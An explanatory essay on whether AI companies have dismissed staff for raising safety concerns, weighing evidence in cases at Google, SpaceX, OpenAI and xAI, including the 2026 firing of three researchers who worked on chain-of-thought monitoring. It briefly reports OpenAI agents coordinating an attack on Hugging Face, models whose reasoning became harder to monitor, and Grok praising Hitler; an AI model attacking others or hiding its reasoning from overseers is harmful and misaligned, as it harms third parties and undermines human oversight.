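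An exception for safety is a possible compromise, and Anthropic moved in this direction in 2024 when McCandlish promised not to enforce old agreements against people who wanted to raise safety concerns. But it can be hard to decide what counts as a safety concern. A former employee who says that a model helps people make pathogens is plainly talking about safety. If she says that the chief executive misleads the board, she might think this is the company's most important safety problem, while its lawyers might regard it as a personal attack. Unless the contract makes clear whether the exception covers such criticism, she has to guess, and it is safer for her not to criticise the chief executive.

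## Have AI companies dismissed staff for raising concerns, and can it be proved?

AI companies have dismissed people who had raised concerns. Proving that they were dismissed because of those concerns is much harder, since managers rarely write down a forbidden motive and the critic has often done something else that the company can cite as the reason.

### Six kinds of evidence

The central question is whether the company would still have dismissed the employee if she had kept quiet and nothing else had changed. Nobody can observe that, so lawyers and investigators look for indirect evidence. They ask whether she complained, whether the person who decided to punish her knew about it, whether she suffered real harm, how soon the harm followed, how the company treated others who did the same, and whether its stated reason is credible.

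Suppose Halden dismisses Ines two weeks after she warns its executives about the failed pathogen test. Its stated reason is that she sent a confidential document to her personal email account.

A dismissed safety tester can easily show that she raised concerns, but this is weaker evidence of retaliation than it would be for an accountant who reported fraud. Testers report faults as part of their work, so almost anyone who loses a job on a safety team can point to a complaint. Dismissal clearly harms the employee, but the two sides may disagree about whether she was dismissed or resigned.

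Halden might defend itself by saying that the head of personnel made the decision and had never heard of the warning. Even if that is true, the head of personnel may have relied on a file put together by the manager whom Ines had embarrassed. American lawyers call this the "cat's paw" problem, in which a biased manager gets an innocent one to do the punishing.

Outsiders probably overrate timing more than any other evidence. If Ines has sent a warning every fortnight for a year, her dismissal will come within 14 days of her last warning whatever Halden's reason, so the short gap is worthless as evidence. Her neighbour Tom has complained once in five years. If Halden had dismissed him on a random day in that period, the chance of it falling within a fortnight after his complaint would have been under 1%, so the same gap is strong evidence in his case.

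The timing of a dismissal can also mislead. An employee who expects to lose her job may complain to protect herself, as the less productive players did in the Hamburg whistleblowing game, so a dismissal that follows a complaint isn't always retaliation. A manager who does want to retaliate can wait six months for a reorganisation, which makes the dismissal look unrelated to the complaint.

The most useful comparison is with colleagues who broke the same rule but hadn't criticised anyone. If Halden caught eleven other people emailing documents home last year and only warned them, its treatment of Ines looks suspicious. Comparing her with other critics is less helpful, because they may have complained about smaller things or to kinder managers. Either comparison can be hard to make, because the company usually holds the records and a small team may have nobody comparable.

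A company that keeps changing its reason for a dismissal may be inventing one. But managers also give a vague reason to avoid an argument, then a blunter one when the employee pushes back. Even a company that gives a false reason may be hiding something other than retaliation, such as a manager's dislike of the employee.

An employer's stated reason for dismissing someone can be true and still be a pretext. Ines may have emailed the document, but if Halden searched her account only because of her warning, she would have kept her job by staying silent.

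### The SpaceX letter

The letter SpaceX engineers wrote in June 2022 is the clearest case of employees criticising a leader by name. SpaceX built rockets and satellites at the time, and became an AI company only in February 2026, when it bought xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer and the maker of the chatbot Grok.

Business Insider reported that SpaceX had settled a flight attendant's sexual misconduct claim against Musk, which he denied. A few weeks later, eight SpaceX engineers helped draft an open letter to management about his sexually charged Twitter posts. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Engineers Fired After Calling Out Elon Musk's Sexual Remarks* reports that they called his behaviour "a frequent source of distraction and embarrassment" and asked executives to distance SpaceX from the posts and enforce its policy against harassment.

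SpaceX fired four employees the next day, citing their role in "conceiving, writing, and distributing the Open Letter" (Santiago, 2026, *SpaceX loses bid to force fired workers' harassment case into arbitration*). Its personnel department then looked for others who had helped, and over the following weeks SpaceX fired four more who admitted helping.

SpaceX cited the letter as its reason, so its motive does not have to be inferred. Its defence has to be that it objected to how the engineers behaved and not to what they thought of Musk. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, told staff that the letter had made employees "feel uncomfortable, intimidated and bullied". An employer can reasonably stop people from pestering colleagues for signatures at work, but that explanation fits the second group poorly if all they had admitted was helping with the draft. A comparison with how SpaceX treated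 someone who circulated a letter praising Musk would help test the defence, but no such case seems to be on record.

SpaceX came close to announcing that it had retaliated, in the ordinary sense of the word. More than four years later, no court or agency has decided whether it broke the law.

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a federal agency, protects the right of most private-sector workers to act together over their working conditions. In January 2024, one of its regional directors accused SpaceX of illegally interrogating, surveilling and retaliating against the eight employees (Eidelson and Grush, 2024). This was a formal accusation, not a finding. SpaceX sued the agency, arguing that the NLRB's structure was unconstitutional, and won an injunction that halted the case.

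SpaceX also argued that it belonged under the National Mediation Board, which oversees railways and airlines. The NLRB's general counsel under President Biden rejected this argument, but President Trump fired her in January 2025, and the general counsel's office later asked the mediation board for its view. The mediation board sided with SpaceX in January 2026, partly because "space transport includes air travel" (Insurance Journal, *Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk's SpaceX*, 2026). On 9 February the NLRB dropped the case for lack of jurisdiction (Labor Relations Update, *NLRB Relinquishes Jurisdiction Over SpaceX Abandoning Yearslong Legal Battle*, 2026).

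SpaceX has denied wrongdoing, and the way the case ended doesn't settle whether it did anything wrong. The outcome also leaves SpaceX employees who had nothing to do with the letter with less recourse if they allege retaliation, because the law for railway and airline workers has no equivalent protection for this kind of collective action.

The engineers had also sued SpaceX and Musk in June 2024 under California law. They claim that Musk ordered the firings, and SpaceX denies the allegations (Brittain, 2026, *SpaceX must face sex-bias claims after appeals court rejects arbitration request*). All eight had signed contracts that sent disputes to private arbitration, but a federal law lets people who allege sexual harassment go to court anyway. On 10 November 2026, an appeals court ruled two to one that the law also covers workers who say they were fired for opposing harassment. The dissenting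 judge feared that saying "the magic words" would now let employees escape arbitration.

The case goes back to the trial judge, and nobody has yet tested the evidence. The engineers can argue their case in public because they complained about harassment, so the ruling does little for AI safety researchers. Someone with the same contract who had criticised her chief executive over bioweapons couldn't use this law and would probably have to argue her case in private.

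### Google's ethics team

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led a Google team that studied AI ethics. In 2020 they and several colleagues wrote a paper about the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. They discussed the energy these models use, the prejudices in their training text, and how easily people mistake fluent output for understanding. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names.

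She replied that she would remove her name if Google told her who had objected and why, and that otherwise they could agree on a date for her to leave. She also emailed an internal mailing list, criticising how Google treated women and minorities and telling colleagues that their work on diversity documents was pointless. In December 2020, Google told her that it accepted her resignation, and that it was making it effective immediately because parts of that email were unacceptable from a manager. She said she hadn't resigned and that Google had fired her.

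Timnit Gebru's offer to discuss a leaving date gives some basis for Google's claim that she resigned. But she hadn't agreed a date with Google when it chose to end her job immediately, citing an email in which she had criticised the company. Google could still say that it objected to a manager telling staff to stop doing part of their work, which is a fairer complaint than objecting to her opinion of its record on diversity.

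The dispute over the paper shows why comparisons matter. Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, said that the authors had submitted it for review a day before the deadline instead of two weeks, and had ignored relevant research. Members of Gebru's team replied that Google often approved papers at short notice. If so, Google enforced the rule selectively, though it might have looked more closely at any paper that criticised one of its main technologies, whoever wrote it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later apologised for the distrust Gebru's departure had caused, but did not concede that the company had retaliated.

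Mitchell protested publicly about Gebru's treatment. In January 2021, Google locked her out of her account, and Axios reported that she had been using automated scripts to search her messages for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Google fired her in February, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, including by moving confidential documents and colleagues' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing.

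Google's stated reason may well have been true. A company has to take it seriously when someone copies other people's private data, even for a good cause. But Mitchell's case shows how hard it is to prove retaliation from inside a company, because the evidence is mostly in the company's files, and an employee who collects it may give the company a legitimate reason to dismiss her.

### Aschenbrenner and the leak

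Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024, reportedly for leaking. He gave a different account that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

He said that in 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent it to some board members. He said the personnel department then formally warned him for doing so. The alleged leak came later and concerned a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. He said he had removed anything sensitive and that colleagues often did the same. OpenAI objected to a line about when it expected to build artificial general intelligence.

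He says OpenAI told him that it was firing him, rather than just warning him, because of the memo. A written record of that statement would be almost direct proof that the company retaliated against him for internal dissent, in this case dissent sent to the board, which is meant to supervise the executives. OpenAI denied this, saying that the concerns he raised internally, including with the board, had not led to his departure. It also disputed his description of its security.

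The timing of the dismissal, months after the memo, does little to show its cause. The best comparison is with how OpenAI treated other employees who shared documents outside the company, but it has published nothing about them. The Information reported that another researcher lost his job at the same time, also over alleged leaking. If that researcher had sent no memo to the board, his dismissal would support OpenAI's explanation.

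Aschenbrenner also said that he was one of the few employees who hadn't signed the November 2023 letter demanding Altman's return, and that OpenAI's investigators asked what he had been doing that week. There are few other public accounts of what happened to those who didn't sign. This is only his account, and not signing was one of several possible reasons for his dismissal. OpenAI again cited the mishandling of information when it dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026.

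### The opponent of "adult mode"

In the other cases, the company's reason had at least some connection with the employee's criticism or the way she made it. The reason OpenAI gave for dismissing a senior safety executive in January 2026 had no such connection. She had opposed "adult mode", a plan to let ChatGPT write erotica for adults, and had raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI fired her within weeks, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex and that her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised. She denies any discrimination.

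Sayidali and her co-authors want stronger protection for whistleblowers. In their brief summary, they treat the dismissal as part of a pattern but concede that almost nobody could prove it was retaliation.

Outsiders can hardly judge this case. Objecting to a risky product was presumably part of her job, so a gap of a few weeks means little unless the dispute over adult mode was unusually bitter. The useful evidence would be the date of the man's complaint, what the investigation found, and how OpenAI had handled similar complaints against executives who supported the product. If he complained before she objected to the launch, her case would be much weaker.

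OpenAI also has a fair reason not to publish any of this. The male employee may have taken a risk too by complaining about someone senior, and if his complaint was justified, the company had to act on it whatever she thought of adult mode. But the same confidentiality would protect a company that had exaggerated a weak complaint to get rid of a critic. Colleagues who didn't know the details could only guess which had happened, and cautious ones might decide not to oppose the next launch.

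### Kim's lawsuit against xAI

Devin Kim has given a far more detailed public account. He joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees, and built tools for collecting training data and studying models. In June 2026 he sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court. His account comes from his lawyers' filing, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which contains one side's allegations, chosen to persuade.

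Kim's complaint mainly blames Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder who became his supervisor in December 2024, rather than Musk. Kim alleges that Musk expected xAI to obey the law and test its models properly, and that Ba defied those instructions. He claims that Ba called AI safety "useless", told him that AI would kill everyone anyway, and misdescribed a coding model to avoid tests that European law required, until Musk intervened. Kim's lawyers also direct some criticism at Musk, linking Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025 to clumsy instructions meant to correct a supposed bias, at a company whose owner wanted its models to reject anything "woke".

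The complaint gives this sequence:

- In December 2024, Kim told Ba and Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, that safety work had too few people and too little support.
- In January 2025, he warned both of them that Grok might help people make bombs or bioweapons.
- In June he began studying Grok's political and racial bias with Hendrycks, and told Ba that the model was biased.
- In July he asked for stronger tests of biological risk and moved to the safety team full time.
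- In August he sent the legal department a report on racial discrimination by the model. Ba received a copy.
- On Friday 12 September he briefed Musk, who told him that Ba had been unable to name a single rubric xAI used to evaluate its models.
- On Monday 15 September, Ba fired him. Kim and Hendrycks had planned a demonstration of their work for around that week.

Kim complained so often from June onwards that almost any dismissal would have come soon after a complaint. He had also been complaining to Ba for nine months, during which xAI kept him on and let him move to the safety team. That does not fit well with the idea that Ba wanted to punish him from the start.

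The timing of the last weekend's events suggests retaliation most strongly. Musk had just criticised Ba in front of Kim, and Ba fired Kim on the next working day. Ba had an obvious motive if he had heard about the meeting, but the complaint doesn't make clear whether he had, so the evidence linking what he knew to the firing is also weakest here.

Kim says Ba told him that the safety project was "not working out". Kim answers with a long account of his achievements, including a promotion and two platforms that researchers relied on every day, but most of these came from his earlier job. They show he was a good engineer, but xAI could argue that he was doing badly on the safety team, where he had spent only two months.

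Hendrycks could be Kim's most important witness. Kim phoned him during the dismissal meeting, and Hendrycks said there was no basis for firing him. According to the complaint, Hendrycks called back that night to say he had argued with Ba again and Ba kept changing his reason for the dismissal. So far this is Kim's account of what Hendrycks told him about Ba, but Hendrycks can testify about it directly. xAI's lawyers would no doubt mention that Kim is now president of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that Hendrycks co-founded. But Hendrycks reportedly objected on the day of the dismissal, well before Kim took that job.

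Kim also claims that xAI fired him partly to stop his equity from vesting. That would be a separate grievance, but it slightly complicates his claim of retaliation, because a company could have the same motive for firing someone who had never complained.

He filed the suit three days before SpaceX planned to go public. The timing probably helped him get attention but doesn't affect whether his claims are true. The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* reported that neither company responded immediately. No formal answer from either company or ruling appears to have become public since. Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* reported that Ba left xAI in February 2026 to return to the University of Toronto. The company may therefore have less reason to defend him, though it could still be liable for what he did as its employee.

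### The cases compared

| Case | What they criticised | To whom | Company's stated reason | Evidence of pretext | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru, Google, 2020 | Language models; Google's record on diversity | Managers, an internal list, readers of the paper | She resigned; her email was unacceptable | She denies resigning; colleagues say Google enforced its review rule unevenly | Apology for the distrust caused, no finding of retaliation |
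| Mitchell, Google, 2021 | Gebru's treatment; race and gender inequity | Google and the public | She took confidential files and private data | She had just protested about Gebru | No finding of retaliation |
| SpaceX engineers, 2022 | Musk's posts | Management and colleagues | They wrote and distributed the letter | None needed, as SpaceX named the letter | Labour board dropped its case; lawsuit continues |
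| Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | Weak security | Colleagues and the board | Leaking | He says OpenAI told him the memo was decisive; OpenAI denies it | No finding of retaliation |
| Safety executive, OpenAI, 2026 | "Adult mode"; child safety | Inside the company | Sex discrimination, which she denies | Timing only | Disputed |
| Kim, xAI, 2025 | Weak safeguards; racial bias in Grok | Ba, Hendrycks, the legal department, Musk | The project was "not working out" | Ba's reasons allegedly changed; Kim had just briefed Musk | Lawsuit pending |

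SpaceX's dismissals have the clearest link to criticism. Among the other cases, Kim's allegations are the most specific, and a court could check many of them against emails and witness testimony. The OpenAI executive's case has the least public evidence. No court or agency has found that the company retaliated in any of the six cases, partly because few of them reached one.

### Why these cases don't give a rate

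Excluding SpaceX, the table lists five people over about five years. Even if all five suffered retaliation, this wouldn't show how risky it is to speak up at an AI company, because outsiders don't know how many employees raised concerns and kept their jobs. The retaliation rate would be 10% if 50 people had raised concerns as serious as these, and 1% if 500 had.

The five are also only the people whose stories became public. Others may have settled privately, gone to arbitration, or signed an exit agreement like OpenAI's old one. Kim would have been missing from this table for months, because anyone who read his departure post would probably have thought he left happily. LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sued by Former Engineer Over Grok Safety Whistleblowing Claims* shows that the post, from October 2025, began "September was my last month at xAI!" and praised the systems his team had built.

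Publicity can also make retaliation look more common than it is, because a critic who kept her job and got promoted is not news.

A company could use its own records to estimate how often it dismisses staff for raising concerns. Suppose it compared 200 employees who had raised serious concerns with 200 others who did similar work equally well but had raised none. If it dismissed 16 of the first group within a year and 10 of the second, about six dismissals would probably be due to the concerns. The company would have good evidence of a problem, but it couldn't tell from the figures which six they were. Without other evidence, each of the 16 would have only a 6 in 16 chance of being one of them, so all would lose if they sued and had to show that retaliation was more likely than not.

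## Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers in autumn 2026, and how did colleagues react?

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026. The company says they broke its rules on sensitive information. The researchers say this was a pretext, and Korbak and Balesni believe they lost their jobs because they put safety first. The two sides agree on much of what happened, but OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

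### Reading a model's reasoning

All three worked on keeping AI systems under human control, and they particularly wanted to protect people's ability to monitor a model's reasoning. Since late 2024, OpenAI's "reasoning models" have tackled hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. People can read these steps and sometimes catch a model preparing to misbehave. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni published a paper as lead authors, urging companies to preserve this kind of monitoring. Wang was a co-author, as were leading figures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

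*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to the company's safety bodies, describes their work at OpenAI. Korbak investigated why the reasoning of OpenAI's newest models had become harder to monitor. Balesni tested models for misbehaviour and worked on an agreement between companies to keep reasoning readable. Wang helped lead the work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. She also coined "pacing", a term for slowing AI development, and a petition signed by 394 OpenAI employees made it popular.

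After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let METR investigate. Korbak was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the inquiry. OpenAI's researchers read the agents' chains of thought to work out how hundreds of agents had co-operated, which would have been much harder if the agents had not written out their reasoning.

The fullest account of what followed is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation that Hindustan Times republished. It describes disagreement inside OpenAI over how much METR could see. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access. According to OpenAI, Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from viewing the company's intellectual property.

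METR hired Ryan Greenblatt to help analyse the agents' logs. He was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, and had also drafted a proposal that companies should not build models that reason for longer while writing down fewer of their steps. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he then gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

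All three had voiced their worries before they were dismissed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, collected some of their public posts from that time. Balesni had written that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

### From the leak to the dismissals

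On 1 September, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its reasoning visible. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he too was worried about a race to build models that nobody can monitor.

The design of OpenAI's models is one of its most valuable secrets. Within weeks, an official told staff that the company was investigating the leak. Its security team called in several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked these three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The investigators found that some of the three had set these messages to delete automatically.

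A week later, OpenAI called all three into separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. Korbak wrote that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

The researchers might have given secrets directly to The Information, or to Greenblatt, who might or might not have passed them on. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Greenblatt told the Journal that he never gives such information to reporters, but even if that is true, it doesn't establish whether the researchers shared any with him. In its public statements, OpenAI accuses the three of mishandling information but doesn't say that they were The Information's source.

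The three also say they had no reason to leak the story, because it undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. This is plausible, since rivals that learn how a technique works may want to copy it. But it isn't conclusive, because someone who wanted the public to worry about unreadable models could also have seen a reason to leak it.

### What OpenAI told each of them

Korbak says OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was how he communicated with METR. In a post on 8 October, quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company gave this reason only verbally and didn't tell him what he had done wrong. He later told the Journal that the complaint was about "unsanctioned channels". He says that talking to METR was his job, and that automatically deleting Signal messages is a basic security practice throughout Silicon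 Valley.

OpenAI responds that it had not approved Signal, and that its use wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. The company's complaint is reasonable, because Korbak also had an official channel for talking to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack. Deleting messages protects them if someone steals the phone, but it also prevents an employer from checking what an employee told an outsider, and leaves an innocent employee with no record to clear his name.

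Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to third-party safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He and Korbak both say that OpenAI's leaders also cited the disappearing messages. Balesni says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything and checked with his managers throughout, and that senior people supported his work on an agreement between companies. If his managers approved each exchange, it is hard to see how talking to these organisations too often could be misconduct, but OpenAI would have a better case if they approved only a general discussion and he went further.

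Wang says OpenAI told her she was dismissed for repeatedly accessing an executive's email, a reason unrelated to outside researchers. According to the letter, the executive had given her access so she could help with recruiting. She says she asked the company almost a year ago to remove that access, but the IT department never did, and the executive's messages arrived mixed with her own. She says that in September she accidentally opened a sensitive one, told the executive within minutes, and again asked for IT to remove her access.

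OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company didn't have a problem with the access itself. OpenAI may instead object because it believes Wang opened more messages than she admits, or used something she read, but it hasn't publicly accused her of either. Wang says she didn't share the email's contents with anyone.

### OpenAI's position

OpenAI first commented on the dismissals without naming anyone, saying that three people had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and that the misconduct went further than sharing information with an outside organisation. On 7 October, a research leader told staff in a memo that OpenAI does not dismiss employees for raising concerns. The researchers posted their letter the next day, and OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly on 9 October.

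The research leaders replied that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They also referred to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but gave no details because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private. They wrote that they forgive good-faith mistakes, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They said they had supported the three researchers' work and valued their willingness to challenge ideas.

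The letter had recommended that OpenAI bring in outside safety auditors as it had promised, keep its models' reasoning readable, and let staff talk openly with outside safety researchers. OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations, though Mowshowitz points out that it would have said so whether or not it meant it. Still, Pachocki had voiced much the same worry about unreadable reasoning a month earlier, so that opinion alone is unlikely to have got anyone dismissed. Pressing for METR to see more, or for an agreement that might stop OpenAI from using a profitable technique, could have annoyed the leadership more.

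OpenAI also told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that all three had violated its policies more than once. This is the most specific detail the company has added to what the researchers say they were told when they were dismissed.

### Agreed and disputed facts

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| Korbak used Signal to talk to Greenblatt | Both sides |
| Wang opened a sensitive email meant for an executive | Wang confirms it, but says it was an accident |
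| Wang had asked OpenAI to remove her access | Wang only |
| OpenAI had authorised Balesni to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt | Balesni only |
| OpenAI gave no written explanation of what information they mishandled | The three researchers only |
| The three broke clear policies, more than once | OpenAI only |
| There was a further breach of trust | OpenAI only, without details |
| The real reason was their safety work | The researchers' belief; OpenAI denies it |

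The letter, OpenAI's reply and parts of the internal memo are public, but the policies in question, the investigation's findings and the messages are not. Outsiders therefore have to rely mostly on each side's account, including on whether the policies were clear. The researchers say that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face inquiry while it was under way.

They also write that there is a rumour inside the company that they shared a memo meant for the board. They call this a mistaken assumption, and say that OpenAI never raised it with them. OpenAI has not connected the rumour with the breach, which it won't describe. It says the breach goes beyond what is in the letter, which mentions the memo.

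### Suspicious timing and an innocent explanation

Wiblin argues that OpenAI's reasons look like pretexts because they were weak and differed from person to person, even though the company dismissed all three at once. He adds that OpenAI later mentioned a bigger breach without saying what it was.

The differing reasons are less suspicious than they seem. An investigator who questions several people about one leak may well find that each broke a different rule, and a company might dismiss them all at once so that none could warn the others or delete anything. OpenAI also didn't invent the larger breach after the letter appeared, since it had said from the start that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group. It is harder to explain why OpenAI reportedly told the researchers something different from what it told the public. If there was a more serious offence, OpenAI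 should have told Korbak about it when it dismissed him.

The dismissal of three prominent critics after a leak inquiry also looks more suspicious than it is. The leak concerned models whose reasoning is hard to read, and OpenAI suspected Greenblatt, so its investigators looked for people who talked to Greenblatt. Those were mostly people who worked on readable reasoning or the METR inquiry, and such people tend to worry about safety. If three quarters of the employees with such outside contacts were open critics, three picked at random would all be critics about 42% of the time. If the three were picked from a whole workforce in which one person in ten was a critic, the chance would be 0.1%. Outsiders who imagine the second situation will overestimate how much the dismissals prove.

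OpenAI was also tightening its security for reasons unrelated to the three. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that staff had long complained that lax controls would let foreign governments easily steal the company's technology. In August, an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure. In mid-October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Nothing public links him to the three researchers, but the case shows that OpenAI's security concerns went beyond embarrassing news stories.

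Both sides could be partly right if OpenAI suddenly became stricter. The researchers may have behaved as people at OpenAI normally did in July, in ways the company no longer tolerated in September. They make a similar point in their letter, writing that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is." Dismissing them after such a change would be harsh, but it would be retaliation only if their criticism affected whom OpenAI chose to punish.

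On the public evidence, it is fairly likely that at least Korbak and Balesni broke some rule or expectation about how to talk to outsiders. It is much less certain whether OpenAI would have dismissed a less critical employee for the same thing.

### What colleagues have said

The letter says that OpenAI's internal and external statements about the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they used to. Korbak told the Journal that colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns.

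This is second-hand evidence from someone with a grievance. He didn't say how many colleagues had told him this, and no current employee seems to have confirmed it under their own name. But frightened employees would be unlikely to do so, and would more likely confide in a dismissed friend than in a reporter. His claim is credible for some people, presumably in the teams closest to his, but it is weak evidence about the rest of the company.

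Mowshowitz observed in October that people at OpenAI had not commented at all, while most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. By contrast, within three days of Altman's dismissal in November 2023, most of the staff had signed the letter demanding his return. Fear of retaliation is one possible explanation for the silence in 2026, but there are others. Employees who didn't know what the investigation had found had little to say, and those who did know were probably not allowed to talk about it. Some may have thought OpenAI was right but not wanted to criticise colleagues who had just lost their jobs.

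Former employees were much less guarded. Pamela Mishkin warned people at OpenAI and other labs that they could lose their jobs at any moment, and called the dismissals a clear effort to weaken outside evaluation. Girish Sastry wrote that OpenAI gives vague explanations and expects people to forget the story. Neither showed any inside knowledge of the investigation. Their posts are evidence that some former staff have little trust in the company, and their distrust may influence friends who still work there.

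Wang urged those friends to act. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, she wrote that she and her colleagues were not the first to leave under suspicious circumstances and might not be the last unless employees took a stand. Current staff do not seem to have protested publicly afterwards.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at about the time of the dismissals and accused it of failing to assess and manage the risks of its models properly, according to Newsbeast's *«Καμπανάκι» από πρώην ερευνητές της OpenAI*. Fear evidently didn't stop him from criticising the company, but he did so as he was leaving. Nothing in the article connects his resignation with the three researchers.

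OpenAI says that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. It could better test for a chilling effect by comparing the number of these contacts in August and November, or the number of safety concerns that staff raised in each month. A sharp fall would support Korbak, though the Hugging Face inquiry would complicate the comparison because it produced an unusual amount of contact over the summer.

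### How a vague rule silences people

A justified dismissal can frighten people as much as an unjust one if they can't tell the difference. Suppose Halden, the invented company where Ines tests models, rightly dismisses three testers for secretly selling a training method to a rival. The three also often talked to outside evaluators. To avoid publicising the theft, Halden tells staff only that they mishandled sensitive information.

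Ines wants to call an evaluator about her pathogen results. She thinks there is a 30% chance that her colleagues were dismissed for calls like this one, and that if they were, she has a 5% risk of being dismissed for calling. Her overall risk is therefore 1.5%. She has $2 million in unvested equity, so the expected cost of the call is $30,000. If the call is worth $10,000 to her, she won't make it. She would if Halden could persuade her that the chance her colleagues were dismissed for ordinary calls was below 10%.

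Halden has frightened her without retaliating against anyone. A rule against retaliation wouldn't reassure her, because she is afraid of accidentally breaking a rule she can't see, not of being punished for criticism. Conscientious employees are likely to be the most cautious in this position, while those who don't care about the rules will go on talking.

OpenAI has reasons to say little. A fuller account could reveal secrets, expose other employees or damage the three researchers' reputations. Some vagueness may also deter leakers, who could otherwise disclose as much as the rules allowed. But a company can explain its rules without discussing individuals. Anthropic did so in October when it told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures, which it considered especially likely to leak. Under a rule like this, Balesni would have known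 in advance that he could discuss most subjects but not the design of a model. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out its own rules just as clearly.

### Developments since October

The researchers' most concrete fear was that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. But ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo, so OpenAI has not cut ties with his former colleagues there either.

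The three called the agreements a retreat from Altman's promise in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Balesni's recollection that outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI. Balesni recalled asking colleagues why they were having these conversations at all after Altman's public commitment, and said nobody had a good answer. If his memory is accurate, he was challenging the company on a current and sensitive subject just before it dismissed him. That is a further possible motive for his dismissal, though the leak inquiry was already under way.

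The agreements also set some terms for what employees can tell outsiders. Apollo, for example, can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from false rumours, but it also means that if an employee tells Apollo something awkward, OpenAI may see it before publication, and on a small team her managers might guess who said it. There appear to be no public general rules for staff who want to contact outside researchers.

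None of the three researchers seems to have sued over the dismissals so far. Engadget reported that the case had caught the attention of lawmakers, but no official inquiry appears to have followed. The letter went to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council, but only research leaders and spokespeople have replied publicly. If any of these bodies has looked into the case, it hasn't announced the result.

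California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of putting growth ahead of safety and obstructing the state's investigation. It also quotes a warning by current and former OpenAI employees about losing control of AI. The lawsuit is about the conduct of OpenAI's agents, not the dismissals, but it might reveal internal records of the inquiry that Korbak and Balesni took part in.

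### Evidence that would settle it

Much of the missing evidence should be in OpenAI's routine records. IT records should show when Wang asked the company to remove her access, and email logs should show how often she opened the executive's messages and whether she forwarded any. If she asked a year ago and opened only one message, the reason she says OpenAI gave for dismissing her would be very weak, but her account would not be credible if she opened dozens.

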